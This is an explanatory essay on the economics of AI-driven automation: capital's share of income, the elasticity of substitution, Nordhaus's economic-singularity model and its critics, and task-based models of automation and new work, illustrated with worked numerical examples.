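# Automated AI training, capital's share of income and the prospect of an economic singularity

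## Income shares, substitution and the meanings of economic singularity

An economic singularity is a lasting, self-reinforcing acceleration of economic growth driven by information technology. The argument for expecting one is that machines could take over the work of building and improving machines. People do that work today, and the supply of people grows slowly. If machines did it, each generation would add to the means of producing the next, and growth might keep accelerating. If production needed no human work, producers would pay no wages, and nearly all income could go to the machines' owners.

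Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described the singularity in economic terms as a boundary in the improvement of computing and artificial intelligence, after which improvements cascade through the economy at a rising pace. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the models economists have built since and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) tracks a dozen indicators of such a shift, including capital's share of income. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more cautious about timing. He argues that production depends on its weak links, and that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

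### How income divides

The labour share is the fraction of income paid for work, including wages, benefits and an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour. The capital share is the rest, which includes the return on machines and software but also depreciation (the loss of value as equipment wears out or goes out of date), rents and profits.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers and 200 machines produce 100 tonnes of grain a year. Each worker earns 0.6 tonnes and each machine rents for 0.2 tonnes. Wages come to 60 tonnes and rentals to 40, so labour's share of income is 60 per cent and capital's is 40 per cent.

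Why should a worker earn 0.6? In a competitive market a firm goes on hiring until one more worker adds exactly as much output as the wage costs. Economists call that addition the marginal product of labour. A firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival. In the grain economy one extra worker, a 1 per cent rise in labour, adds 0.6 tonnes, a 0.6 per cent rise in output. The percentage gain in output from 1 per cent more of an input is that input's output elasticity, and under competition it equals the input's share of income:

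output elasticity of labour = (marginal product × L) / Y = (wage × L) / Y = labour share

Here L is the quantity of labour and Y is output. The same holds for capital. If doubling both inputs doubles output, payments to labour and capital together equal output, leaving no pure profit.

The middle step does not hold under monopoly. A monopolist that expands has to cut its price on everything it sells, so it stops hiring while an extra worker would still add output worth more than the wage. Suppose firms throughout the grain economy charge 20 per cent more than their marginal cost, with unchanged technology. Labour's output elasticity is still 0.6, but its share of income falls to 0.6/1.2, or 50 per cent. Machine rentals fall to 33 per cent of income, and the remaining 17 per cent is profit. Counting profit as capital income, the capital share has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, although the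 output elasticity of machines is still 0.4.

Income statistics are an unreliable measure of the progress of automation. Nordhaus concedes that the growth model concerns capital's output elasticity, which nobody can observe, and that capital's income share matches it only under competition. That assumption looks doubtful in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main segments of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high margins and are protected by high barriers to entry.

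### The elasticity of substitution

Whether more machines raise or lower capital's share of income depends on how easily machines replace workers, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the rental price of machines falls by 1 per cent relative to wages, cost-minimising firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ per cent. Equivalently, the relative rental price must fall by 1/σ per cent for firms to use 1 per cent more machines per worker. Capital's income relative to labour's therefore changes by about 1 − 1/σ per cent. If σ is below one, the fall in price outweighs the rise in quantity, so adding machines reduces the share of income that goes to their owners.

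Trammell and Korinek (2020) illustrate this in an earlier version of their survey. Food substitutes poorly for other goods, and when it was much scarcer people spent a larger part of their incomes on it. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, so spending shifted towards them as they became plentiful. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. At the extremes, σ is zero for left and right shoes and infinite for inputs that can replace each other at a fixed rate.

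The usual way to build σ into a model is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the quantity of capital. A and B are levels of technology, which make each unit of capital or labour count for more. Multiply capital by its marginal product, divide by output, and capital's share comes out as (AK/Y)^ρ. Labour's share is (BL/Y)^ρ by the same route. Dividing one by the other, and choosing units of labour so that B equals one, leaves

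capital income / labour income = (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Many versions of the function give each input a constant weight, which sets the starting shares but doesn't affect how they change. At σ = 1 the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a), and capital's share equals the exponent a, however much capital there is.

The table starts the grain economy at its competitive capital share of 40 per cent and then raises effective capital per worker, AK/L.

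| σ | Exponent (σ − 1)/σ | Capital share after a tenfold rise | Capital share after a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 51% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 68% | 95% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 87% | 99.9% |

If σ is above one, labour's share eventually falls towards zero, but this can take a long time. With σ at 1.25, labour still receives more than a quarter of income after effective capital has grown a thousandfold.

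The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines whether output can keep growing through the accumulation of machines alone. When σ is below one, labour becomes the scarce input, and adding capital can only raise output towards a ceiling of BL. When σ is exactly one, there is no ceiling, but growth from accumulation alone fades towards zero. When σ is above one, accumulation can sustain growth without more workers.

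Trammell and Korinek, relying on a review of the evidence by Gechert and colleagues, put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at no more than one today. They treat Piketty and Zucman's claim that it is already above one as a departure from the consensus. But σ can change with technology, and much of the case for a singularity rests on the expectation that AI will push it above one.

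### A smaller share and a higher wage

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share drops from 60 to 10 per cent, labour's income rises from 60 to 100. With the same number of workers, average pay increases by two-thirds.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows how more AI can raise wages while lowering labour's share of income. In its model, AI and people do tasks together, physical capital is a separate input, and σ measures how easily AI replaces labour. In the baseline, σ is 2 and AI receives 20.6 per cent of the income from those tasks. Ten per cent more AI capital raises that share to 21.4 per cent. More AI lowers labour's share whenever σ is above one but, with physical capital held fixed, lowers the wage only when σ is above roughly 3. The wage threshold depends on the model's assumptions, since it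 equals one divided by physical capital's weight in production, which is 0.33 here.

How unequal a high capital share would make a society depends on who owns the capital. The share does not measure inequality between people, because a nurse with a pension fund receives capital income and a chief executive's salary is labour income.

### Kaldor's stable shares

In articles of 1957 and 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed roughly constant income shares and steady growth in output per worker among the regularities of industrial growth. Capital's share in the rich countries stayed at about a third for a long time. Economists dispute how far labour's share has fallen since, partly because of how statisticians measure it.

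Income shares can stay constant even if σ does not equal one. With B written back into the formula, the ratio of capital income to labour income depends on AK/BL. Capital per worker rose enormously over the industrial era, but if technology made each worker more effective at the same pace, AK/BL and the income shares stayed constant, whatever the value of σ. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect this when σ is at or below one. Capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so labour is the bottleneck and inventions that make workers more productive tend to be the most profitable. By the same reasoning, past stability is a poor guide to an economy with σ above one, where inventors would profit more from improving machines.

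### AI capital, training and inference

AI capital is the computing hardware and software that firms own as capital and use to produce AI work. It covers chips, the servers and data centres that hold them, and trained models. No single line of the national accounts matches it. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for statisticians, places AI within computer software, ideally as a separately reported item, and excludes hardware for practical reasons. It also excludes the cost of training data from the value of AI that a firm develops for itself, because statisticians who record data as a separate asset would otherwise count that cost twice.

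Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the human and machine work of preparing, running and checking that computation. Inference is running the trained model to do work. The same data centre can do both, but the accounting differs. In examples from Carpinelli and colleagues, a laboratory that trains a new model on a rented cloud is investing in research and development, while a carmaker whose production line relies on inference is buying an intermediate input, much as it buys electricity. The carmaker's purchase does not appear directly in GDP as final spending, though it may well replace wages in the carmaker's costs.

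Part of what customers pay for AI becomes salaries rather than capital income, because recruiting and keeping talented staff is among AI laboratories' largest costs, along with computing. Chips also go out of date quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income over a long enough period, because owners must replace the equipment so often. The capital share includes depreciation, so a shift towards short-lived chips could raise it without making owners correspondingly richer.

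In the CES function, inference is work that AK performs, and training is one of the things that raise A. While people do most of the training, A rises at the pace of human research. If AI did that work, one model's inference would be used to train its successor, and A would depend on the capital already in place. In this simplest form of the feedback loop, the path of growth depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. People have used "singularity" for quite different growth paths.

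### Three meanings of singularity

In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which output becomes infinite. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type II" growth explosion. Their simplest example is a technology whose growth rate rises with its own level:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ), with φ above zero

The solution passes every finite value before the date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. Suppose output starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year, and the growth rate rises in proportion to output. By year 25 output has doubled and growth is 4 per cent. By year 45 output is 10 and growth is 20 per cent, and in year 50 output becomes infinite. Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising so that output would reach infinity in finite time if the model held for ever. The date when output would become infinite is a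 finite-time singularity. As Trammell and Korinek point out, physics rules out infinite output, and the real possibility is an economy that follows such a curve for a while, until land or energy runs short.

Growth can also be faster than exponential but remain finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call "Type I". This happens when machines do all the work of production, so that Y = AK, and technology improves at a constant rate g. Ignoring depreciation, output then grows at g + sA, where s is the fraction of output that people invest, and this rate rises without limit as A rises. If growth again starts at 2 per cent and the growth rate itself rises by 5 per cent a year, growth passes 20 per cent after about 47 years and is about 23 per cent in year 50, when the explosive path has ended.

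Nordhaus needed a marker observable in data, so he dated the singularity to when growth crosses 20 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. Crossing the threshold doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating. An economy that settled at a steady 20 per cent would also qualify, and the two illustrative paths cross the threshold only about two years apart, although only one of them is heading for infinity.

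Even specialists mix these meanings. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data and the data improve automation. Together with capital accumulation, this process makes output unbounded in finite time, though either process alone gives only finite growth. The paper likens its result to Nordhaus's "supply-side singularity", but in Nordhaus's model growth rises without limit while remaining finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek generally avoided the word "singularity" because they found it used for so many different things.

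## Nordhaus's argument that a rising capital share speeds up growth

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science, wrote that computers would in his own time be able to do anything a person can do. Yet he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong to treat capital's share of income as nearly constant. If that share rises, growth can accelerate even if technology improves no faster than before.

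### The supply-side model

The model has two inputs, labour (L) and information capital (K), such as computers and software. Labour is fixed or grows slowly, at a rate n. Each year people invest a constant fraction s of output in new information capital, and a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out. The productivity of capital, A, rises at a constant rate h, but nothing makes the workers themselves more productive. Output is Y = F(AK, L), and doubling both inputs doubles it.

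Output growth is then a weighted sum of the growth of the inputs. If α is capital's output elasticity,

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

growth of K = sY/K − δ

Under competition, α equals capital's share of income. Suppose that share is one third, h is 10 per cent, the capital stock grows at 5 per cent and labour is constant. Effective capital grows at 15 per cent a year, but output grows at only 5 per cent because labour, which isn't growing, has two-thirds of the weight. With a capital share of 80 per cent, the same inputs would make output grow at 12 per cent. Output would then grow faster than the capital stock, so saving would rise relative to the stock and capital would grow faster too.

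Whether capital's share, α, changes depends on σ. When σ equals one, α is constant and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α), which is 5 per cent in the example.

When σ is above one, α rises towards one as effective capital outgrows labour, so growth never settles at a fixed rate. It would settle at 10 per cent if α stopped at one half, and at 40 per cent if α stopped at 80 per cent. Eventually output is nearly proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK with c a constant, and growth is close to h + scA − δ. With h at 10 per cent, the term scA doubles about every seven years. This is Aghion and colleagues' "Type I" growth, with output finite at every date.

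The acceleration needs both technical progress and saving. Without progress, scA would be constant and growth would level off. Without saving, growth could not exceed the larger of h and n.

When σ is below one, α falls towards zero and output growth falls towards n, so income per head stops rising. Starting from a capital share of one third, with σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker raises output by 43 per cent. A thousandfold rise increases output by just under 50 per cent, and the gain can never exceed 50 per cent. In that case, Nordhaus concludes, rapid improvement in information technology eventually becomes irrelevant to the economy. People need food as well as information, and production also needs labour, energy and materials.

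### Growth and wages in the simulation

To see how soon the acceleration might come, Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital productivity rising at 10 per cent a year and σ at 1.25. Growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. It crosses 20 per cent a year, his marker for the singularity, at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent. If effective capital grows more slowly, the same thing happens much later.

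The CES formula explains the long wait. Raising capital's share from one third to 80 per cent means raising the ratio of capital income to labour income from 0.5 to 4, an eightfold increase. That ratio varies with effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 1.25 the power is one fifth, so effective capital per worker must rise by a factor of 8⁵, or 32,768. At σ = 2 the power is one half, so a 64-fold rise is enough. Technical progress of 10 per cent a year would by itself take about 109 years to produce the first increase and 44 years to produce the second, though saving shortens both periods. At σ = 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from one in real data, effective capital per worker must rise 8.6 billion-fold.

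Each row of the table takes capital's share from one third to 80 per cent, and labour's from two-thirds to 20 per cent.

| σ | Effective capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | × 32,768 | × 412 | × 123 |
| 2 | × 64 | × 11 | × 3.3 |
| 5 | × 13 | × 4.5 | × 1.35 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | × 8 | × 3.3 | unchanged |

Wages rise in all but the last row because abundant capital makes each worker more productive, provided the two are not perfect substitutes. In the CES function, with progress confined to capital, the wage grows 1/σ times as fast as output per worker, or four-fifths as fast at σ = 1.25. In the simulation, wage growth reaches 200 per cent a year by year 80, even as labour's share approaches zero. Trammell and Korinek confirm that wages rise for any finite σ above one. A given rise in capital's share therefore raises wages far more when machines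 are poor substitutes for workers than when they are good ones, but it also takes far longer.

The simulation has only one kind of worker. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital substitutes perfectly for unskilled workers and imperfectly for skilled ones. In that economy, unskilled wages fall in step with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for being able to add several columns of figures at once, until adding machines arrived. Computers could also replace skilled workers first, such as doctors and teachers.

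### The demand side and Baumol's cost disease

Consumers can substitute too. In Nordhaus's demand-side model people buy two goods, which he calls information and handicrafts. Firms make both from a single bundle of inputs, whose productivity rises at a rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. Competition passes the gains on to buyers, so information becomes steadily cheaper relative to handicrafts. For a given quantity of inputs, consumption growth is the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by each good's share of spending. With σ now measuring how readily consumers switch between the goods, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at

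(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

Suppose productivity grows at 10 per cent a year in information (h₁) and not at all in the other industry (h₂), and spending starts evenly divided between them, so consumption grows at 5 per cent. If σ is 1.25, information takes 78 per cent of spending after 50 years, and growth is 7.8 per cent. If σ is 0.5, information's share falls to less than 8 per cent and growth to under 0.8 per cent, even though the rate of productivity growth within each industry has not changed.

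The slowdown is known as Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol argued that industries with slow productivity growth, such as the performing arts, become relatively expensive and absorb a growing share of spending, which slows overall growth. Farming shows what happens to an industry with fast productivity growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that agriculture was once so large a part of the economy that its productivity largely determined total growth. Machines then made food plentiful, people valued additional food less, and agriculture's share of GDP shrank, so further gains in farming now have little effect on total growth.

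Nordhaus calls the opposite case, in which spending moves towards the fast-improving industries, Baumol's "euphoria". He found that shifts in American consumer spending since 1929 had instead caused a mild cost disease, lowering growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

Even in the euphoria case, growth in the example can approach 10 per cent but never pass it, because consumers use up the information they buy and none of it becomes an input to further production. On the supply side, output becomes new capital, which produces more output. In his 2015 draft, Nordhaus wrote that a singularity could arise from either side. He corrected this in his January 2017 revision to say that only substitution in production can make growth unbounded, and left the supply-side equations and the simulation unchanged.

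### How much depends on the premises

If capital's income share rises only because firms gain power to raise prices, α need not change, and the model does not predict faster growth. In the model, growth accelerates because production comes to depend less on labour, and the rising capital share accompanies the acceleration without causing it.

Nordhaus set σ at 1.25 in his simulation, the highest of the estimates he reviews, which range from 0.7 to 1.25. He sees no reason for σ to stay constant. It could fall as computers finish taking over the tasks that suit them and only unsuitable ones remain. His examples of what AI would have to take over include laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children.

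It could also rise, partly because of the wage growth in the simulation. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine able to do a person's work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable, even if wages must first rise a hundredfold. From then on, machines and people are perfect substitutes at the margin, and accumulating more capital no longer raises wages. So the wage growth in Nordhaus's simulation could eventually make such machines profitable and so stop, even as the economy kept growing.

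Technical progress in the model is exogenous, so A rises by 10 per cent a year whatever happens in the economy. More capital yields more output but no faster research. The result is striking because growth accelerates even though innovation does not, but the model leaves out the feedback loop in which machines improve machines. If AI did speed up research, A would grow faster than the model allows. If computers stopped improving, the acceleration would stop.

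The model also applies each year's progress to the whole capital stock, so a ten-year-old computer improves as fast as a new one. But installed chips don't get faster, although better software can make them more useful. If progress came only with new machines, the long-run growth rate would no longer include the term h but would still include scA, so growth would still accelerate, but the acceleration would start later.

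The argument depends little on the saving rate being constant. People who expect to be much richer might save less, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating.

The model's definition of labour is a more serious simplification. The 2015 draft includes all capital other than information capital in L, and the 2017 revision includes all other inputs. L then covers factories, land and energy as well as workers, and a σ above one means that computers can readily replace all of them. The share that tends to one is therefore information capital's alone. Capital's share in the national accounts also includes income from buildings and other assets, so a rise in it needn't be the rise that the model describes.

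In Trammell and Korinek's model, if machines replace workers but land earns a fixed 5 per cent of income, growth no longer accelerates for ever. It settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress, which here means an equal improvement in all inputs. With progress of 1 per cent a year, growth is 20 per cent, which meets Nordhaus's threshold but is not unbounded. Nordhaus replies to worries about resources that producers can economise on them as fast as output grows. He notes that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Computation is a favourable example, because it can shrink onto ever smaller chips in a way that housing and food cannot.

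### Hanson's criticism

Robin Hanson, an economist who had published his own growth model of machine intelligence in 2001, responded to the 2015 draft in *Failed Singularity Model*. Nordhaus had listed six economic trends that should appear if the model were right. Hanson said four were moving the opposite way, and added that the best estimates put σ below one. The other two fitted the model but implied that growth of 20 per cent was a century or more away. He still thought the paper set a good standard for later work, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

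Hanson's point about σ was an addition to the draft's list, but the article Nordhaus published in 2021 included it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* gives easy substitution of capital for labour as the first of the article's six indicators. The 2017 revision also tests for it and rates the evidence on σ as ambiguous rather than negative. That verdict is milder than Hanson's, but it still doesn't support the value of 1.25 used in the simulation.

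One reply to Hanson is that the data are old, ending in 2014. Coefficient Giving also doubts that such broad statistics would give much warning, since figures on the economic value of machine learning should change earlier. On that view, the tests are evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but little evidence about the second half of the century. Nordhaus himself became more guarded. The published introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the finding that the singularity is not near a "tentative conclusion" and presents the tests as a source of early warning.

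Hanson's objection is strong against the claim that the American economy was already on the model's path. It is much weaker against the claim that AI will put the economy on that path by raising σ, because we cannot tell from data before such a change whether it will happen. But anyone who defends the model this way must also give up its reassuring estimate of a century or more. That estimate extends past trends in a straight line, and we could not rely on those trends if σ rose.

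## How automating tasks changes the split between labour and capital

Nordhaus represented the ease of replacing workers with a single number, σ, and asked what would follow if it were above one. Economists who study automation usually use task models, in which firms produce output by combining many tasks. Labour does each task until somebody automates it, and after that capital can do it. How much income then moves to capital depends on how firms respond when a task becomes cheap, and on whether people find new tasks.

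### Zeira's model and a ten-task economy

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs but raise the capital. Aghion and colleagues give a simplified version. With ten equally important tasks it is

Y = A × X₁^0.1 × X₂^0.1 × … × X₁₀^0.1

where X₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, and so on. One worker produces one unit of any task, and one machine produces one unit of any automated task. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so when a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper, firms use 1 per cent more of it and spend the same as before. Each task therefore receives a tenth of income, whatever its price. If machines do three of the ten tasks, capital's share of income is 30 per cent.

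Suppose this economy has 70 workers and 300 machines, and A is one. Machines do three tasks, with 100 machines on each, and people do seven, with ten workers on each. Output is 20 units, and a worker earns ten times what a machine rents for. Automating a fourth task leaves 75 machines on each automated task, moves the workers into the remaining six, and raises capital's share to 40 per cent. Output rises by 23 per cent because machines are cheaper than workers. Labour's share falls to 60 per cent, but total wages rise by 5.5 per cent because output is larger.

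For any number of tasks, the model reduces to the Cobb–Douglas function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), apart from a constant. The exponent α, which is also capital's share of income, equals the fraction of tasks that machines do. If tasks differ in importance, each is weighted by its share of spending.

An invention has no effect until firms adopt it, and they adopt it only if the machine costs less than the worker. Zeira found that labour-saving inventions therefore spread only in countries with high productivity, where wages are high, and that their adoption widens the gap between rich and poor countries. Machines may thus do a smaller fraction of tasks than they could.

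Zeira's model fits the historical record poorly. In the simplified version, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1 per cent, output per worker grows by 1.4 per cent a year when machines do three of ten tasks and by 10 per cent when they do nine. The model therefore implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share, but Kaldor found both roughly constant. Zeira later acknowledged the problem in *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018), which lists among the 1998 model's shortcomings that labour's share goes to zero in the long run.

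### Why cheap goods can keep capital's share low

Aghion and colleagues changed one assumption. In their model tasks are gross complements, so when a task becomes cheaper, firms use only a little more of it and spend less on it in total. The symbol ε will stand here for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to keep it apart from σ, the elasticity between capital and labour. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks,

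capital income / labour income = [β/(1 − β)]^(1/ε) × (K/L)^(−(1−ε)/ε)

The first term rises as machines take over more tasks. The second falls as capital per worker grows, because plentiful machines make automated goods cheap. When ε is 0.5, the formula becomes [β/(1 − β)]² divided by K/L.

In a hypothetical economy where machines do 90 per cent of tasks and there are 162 machines per worker, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 81/162, or one half, so capital receives a third of income. If producers then automate half of the remaining tasks and the number of machines stays the same, capital's share rises to 69 per cent. If the number of machines per worker later grows to about four and a half times its original level, the share falls back to a third.

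The table shows how much capital it takes to keep capital's share at a third as automation proceeds, with ε at 0.5.

| Tasks that machines do | Machines per worker | Quantity of each automated good, relative to each labour-made good | Price, relative to a labour-made good | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 33% |
| 90% | 162 | 18 | 1/324 | 33% |
| 99% | 19,602 | 198 | 1/39,204 | 33% |

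In the last row, machines do 99 of every 100 tasks, but people still earn two-thirds of all income. Firms use 198 times as much of each automated good as of the labour-made one, but each automated unit costs almost nothing, so firms spend half as much on all 99 automated goods combined as on the one that people make.

Jones sees this pattern in computing. Information technology's share of American value added has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent since 1985, even though computers have spread everywhere, because their prices fell so fast. He also calculates that, since software is about 2 per cent of GDP, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. In a competitive market the price of software would then fall to zero, and its owners would earn nothing from it. A monopolist could keep the price up, and spending would then shift away from the automated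 good less than the model implies.

Automation in this model has the same effect as making workers more productive, a result Aghion and colleagues call surprising. It concentrates a given workforce on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour, and it spreads the machines over more tasks, so each gets less capital. When tasks are complements, this is equivalent to improving labour and diluting capital. As explained in the discussion of Kaldor's facts, progress that makes workers more effective can leave income shares unchanged while capital accumulates.

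### The conditions for a stable share

Nothing in the formula makes capital grow at the pace the table requires. Aghion and colleagues found one case in which it does. Each year, producers automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do, so automation approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it. If θ is 1 per cent, machines do 63 per cent of tasks after a century and 99 per cent after about 460 years. Output growth tends to θ/(1 − ε), which is 2 per cent a year when ε is 0.5, and capital's share tends to

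[(growth + δ)/s]^((1−ε)/ε)

where s and δ are the rates of saving and depreciation, as in Nordhaus's model. With δ at 5 per cent and s at 21 per cent, the share is 0.07/0.21, or one third. In the simulation that Aghion and colleagues ran, it likewise started at zero and levelled off at around a third.

Higher saving lowers capital's share in this formula. If people invested 35 per cent of output instead of 21, the extra machines would make automated goods cheaper, and capital's share of income would fall to 20 per cent.

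Faster automation raises capital's share of income. If producers automate 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the share tends to 62 per cent. At 8 per cent or more it tends to 100 per cent, because tasks move to machines faster than saving can make the machines abundant. Pascual Restrepo, an economist whose own model of automation appears below, worked out that this threshold exists. Its value of 8 per cent depends on the numbers chosen here, but the comforting result holds only for gradual automation. An AI that took over nine-tenths of the remaining tasks within a decade would be well past the threshold.

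The case also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, but machines also improve at the tasks they already do, as when a combine harvester replaces a simple tractor. When tasks are complementary, better machines reduce capital's share, just as more machines do. These improvements could exactly offset the effect of automation, but Aghion and colleagues admit that this looks like a coincidence. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes later work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu in which the two effects do balance, even when machines are far from doing every task.

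Capital's share stays constant only if the ratio β/(1 − β) grows at (1 − ε) times the growth rate of capital per worker. If capital per worker grows at 2 per cent a year and ε is 0.5, producers must automate another 0.25 per cent of all tasks each year when machines do half of them, and another 0.09 per cent when machines do 90 per cent. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge condition, and say economists don't know enough about how firms choose what to automate to tell whether actual automation would be faster or slower than this.

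Even if the condition held, growth would not be steady. With constant shares, output growth equals g + β × (growth of capital), where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If g is 2 per cent and capital grows at 3 per cent, output grows at 3 per cent when machines do a third of tasks and at 4 per cent when they do two-thirds. Capital then accumulates faster as well. Growth can therefore accelerate while capital's share stays constant, so a stable share in the statistics does not prove that automation has had little effect.

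In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, automation comes in bursts. Machines take over new tasks for thirty years, then take over none for the next thirty but keep improving, and the cycle repeats. Capital's share rises in the first period and falls in the second. The researchers could choose numbers that made the economy look roughly like the recent United States, with a high capital share and slow growth. They could equally make the share rise or fall afterwards, so the resemblance is weak evidence about what comes next.

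### Substitution within a task and between tasks

Whether capital's share of income rises depends both on how easily AI can replace labour within a task and on how easily one task can substitute for another. The two can be very different. The common argument that AI must be a close substitute for labour, because it can already do what a programmer or translator does, addresses only substitution within a task.

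Nakamura and Zeira give the example of a taxi driver, who drives the car, makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares. A self-driving system can replace the driver entirely in the first task, so within that task the elasticity of substitution is infinite. But no amount of extra driving will collect a fare. Jones and Tonetti build both facts into their model. For each task i,

output of task i = (machine productivity × machines) + (labour productivity × workers)

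so firms simply use whichever is cheaper per unit of output. Between tasks, the elasticity ε is below one. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links, because even an infinite amount of all tasks but one leaves total output finite.

The σ in Nordhaus's model is a third quantity, which describes how the whole economy's ratio of machines to workers responds to their relative price. If the list of automated tasks is fixed, σ equals ε. But when machines become cheaper, firms usually automate more tasks too, which makes σ larger than ε.

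Suppose there are 100 tasks that each account for 1 per cent of costs, machines do 50 of them, and ε is 0.5. Machines then become 10 per cent cheaper relative to workers. If firms automate no new tasks, they use 5 per cent more machines per worker, and capital's income falls by about 5 per cent relative to labour's. If the lower price also leads firms to automate two more tasks, each one takes away about 2 per cent of labour's work and adds about 2 per cent to the work of machines, so the ratio of machines to workers rises by a further 8 per cent. The total rise is 13 per cent, so σ is 1.3, and capital's income rises by about 3 per cent relative to labour's, even though the tasks are just as complementary as before.

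This makes the evidence on σ harder to interpret. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.4 to 0.5. If the list of automated tasks barely changed over the period in the data, such an estimate would mostly reflect ε and would be a poor guide to a period in which AI changed the list quickly. Nor would AI matching people at many tasks show that σ is above one. As long as people still do some necessary tasks and ε is below one, adding machines without automating more tasks raises output only towards a ceiling.

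### Displacement and new tasks

Aghion and colleagues take the list of tasks as given. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) instead models an economy in which researchers can either automate an existing task or create a new one that people do better than machines.

In this account, automation has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines, which lowers labour's share of income. The productivity effect is the gain from doing those tasks more cheaply, which raises output and so the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Total wages fall only if the displacement effect is larger.

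In the ten-task economy, automating the fourth task raised wages by 5.5 per cent because a worker cost ten times as much as a machine. If the same economy had only 90 machines, a worker would cost only three times as much as a machine. Automating the fourth task would then raise output by only 9 per cent, and total wages would fall by 6.5 per cent. Labour's share falls from 70 to 60 per cent in both cases. Automation is therefore more likely to reduce total wages when machines have only a small advantage over the workers they replace.

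Jones and Tonetti point out that when machines improve gradually, firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself produces no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. In their accounts of the American economy, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They call one step in that calculation "heroic" because they relied on an AI research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated.

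New tasks for workers offset automation by raising labour's share of income. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings labour back into production. Repairing computers and entering data into spreadsheets, for example, did not exist as tasks a century ago. In their 2018 model, each new task replaces the oldest one, which is already automated, so the number of tasks stays constant. In the ten-task economy with four tasks automated, one such replacement lowers capital's share from 40 back to 30 per cent.

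Labour's share is stable in the model because researchers pursue profit. When machines take over tasks, productivity rises by more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Further automation then becomes less profitable, and inventing new tasks for labour becomes more profitable. If researchers create too many new tasks, labour becomes expensive and automation becomes profitable again. In a research brief on the same work, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say there is no guarantee that this force is strong enough to keep labour's share stable.

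It fails if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, in which case every task is eventually automated in the model. In a less drastic case, automating tasks becomes permanently easier than inventing new ones, and the economy could settle down again with a lower labour share.

### Whether new tasks fit with weak links

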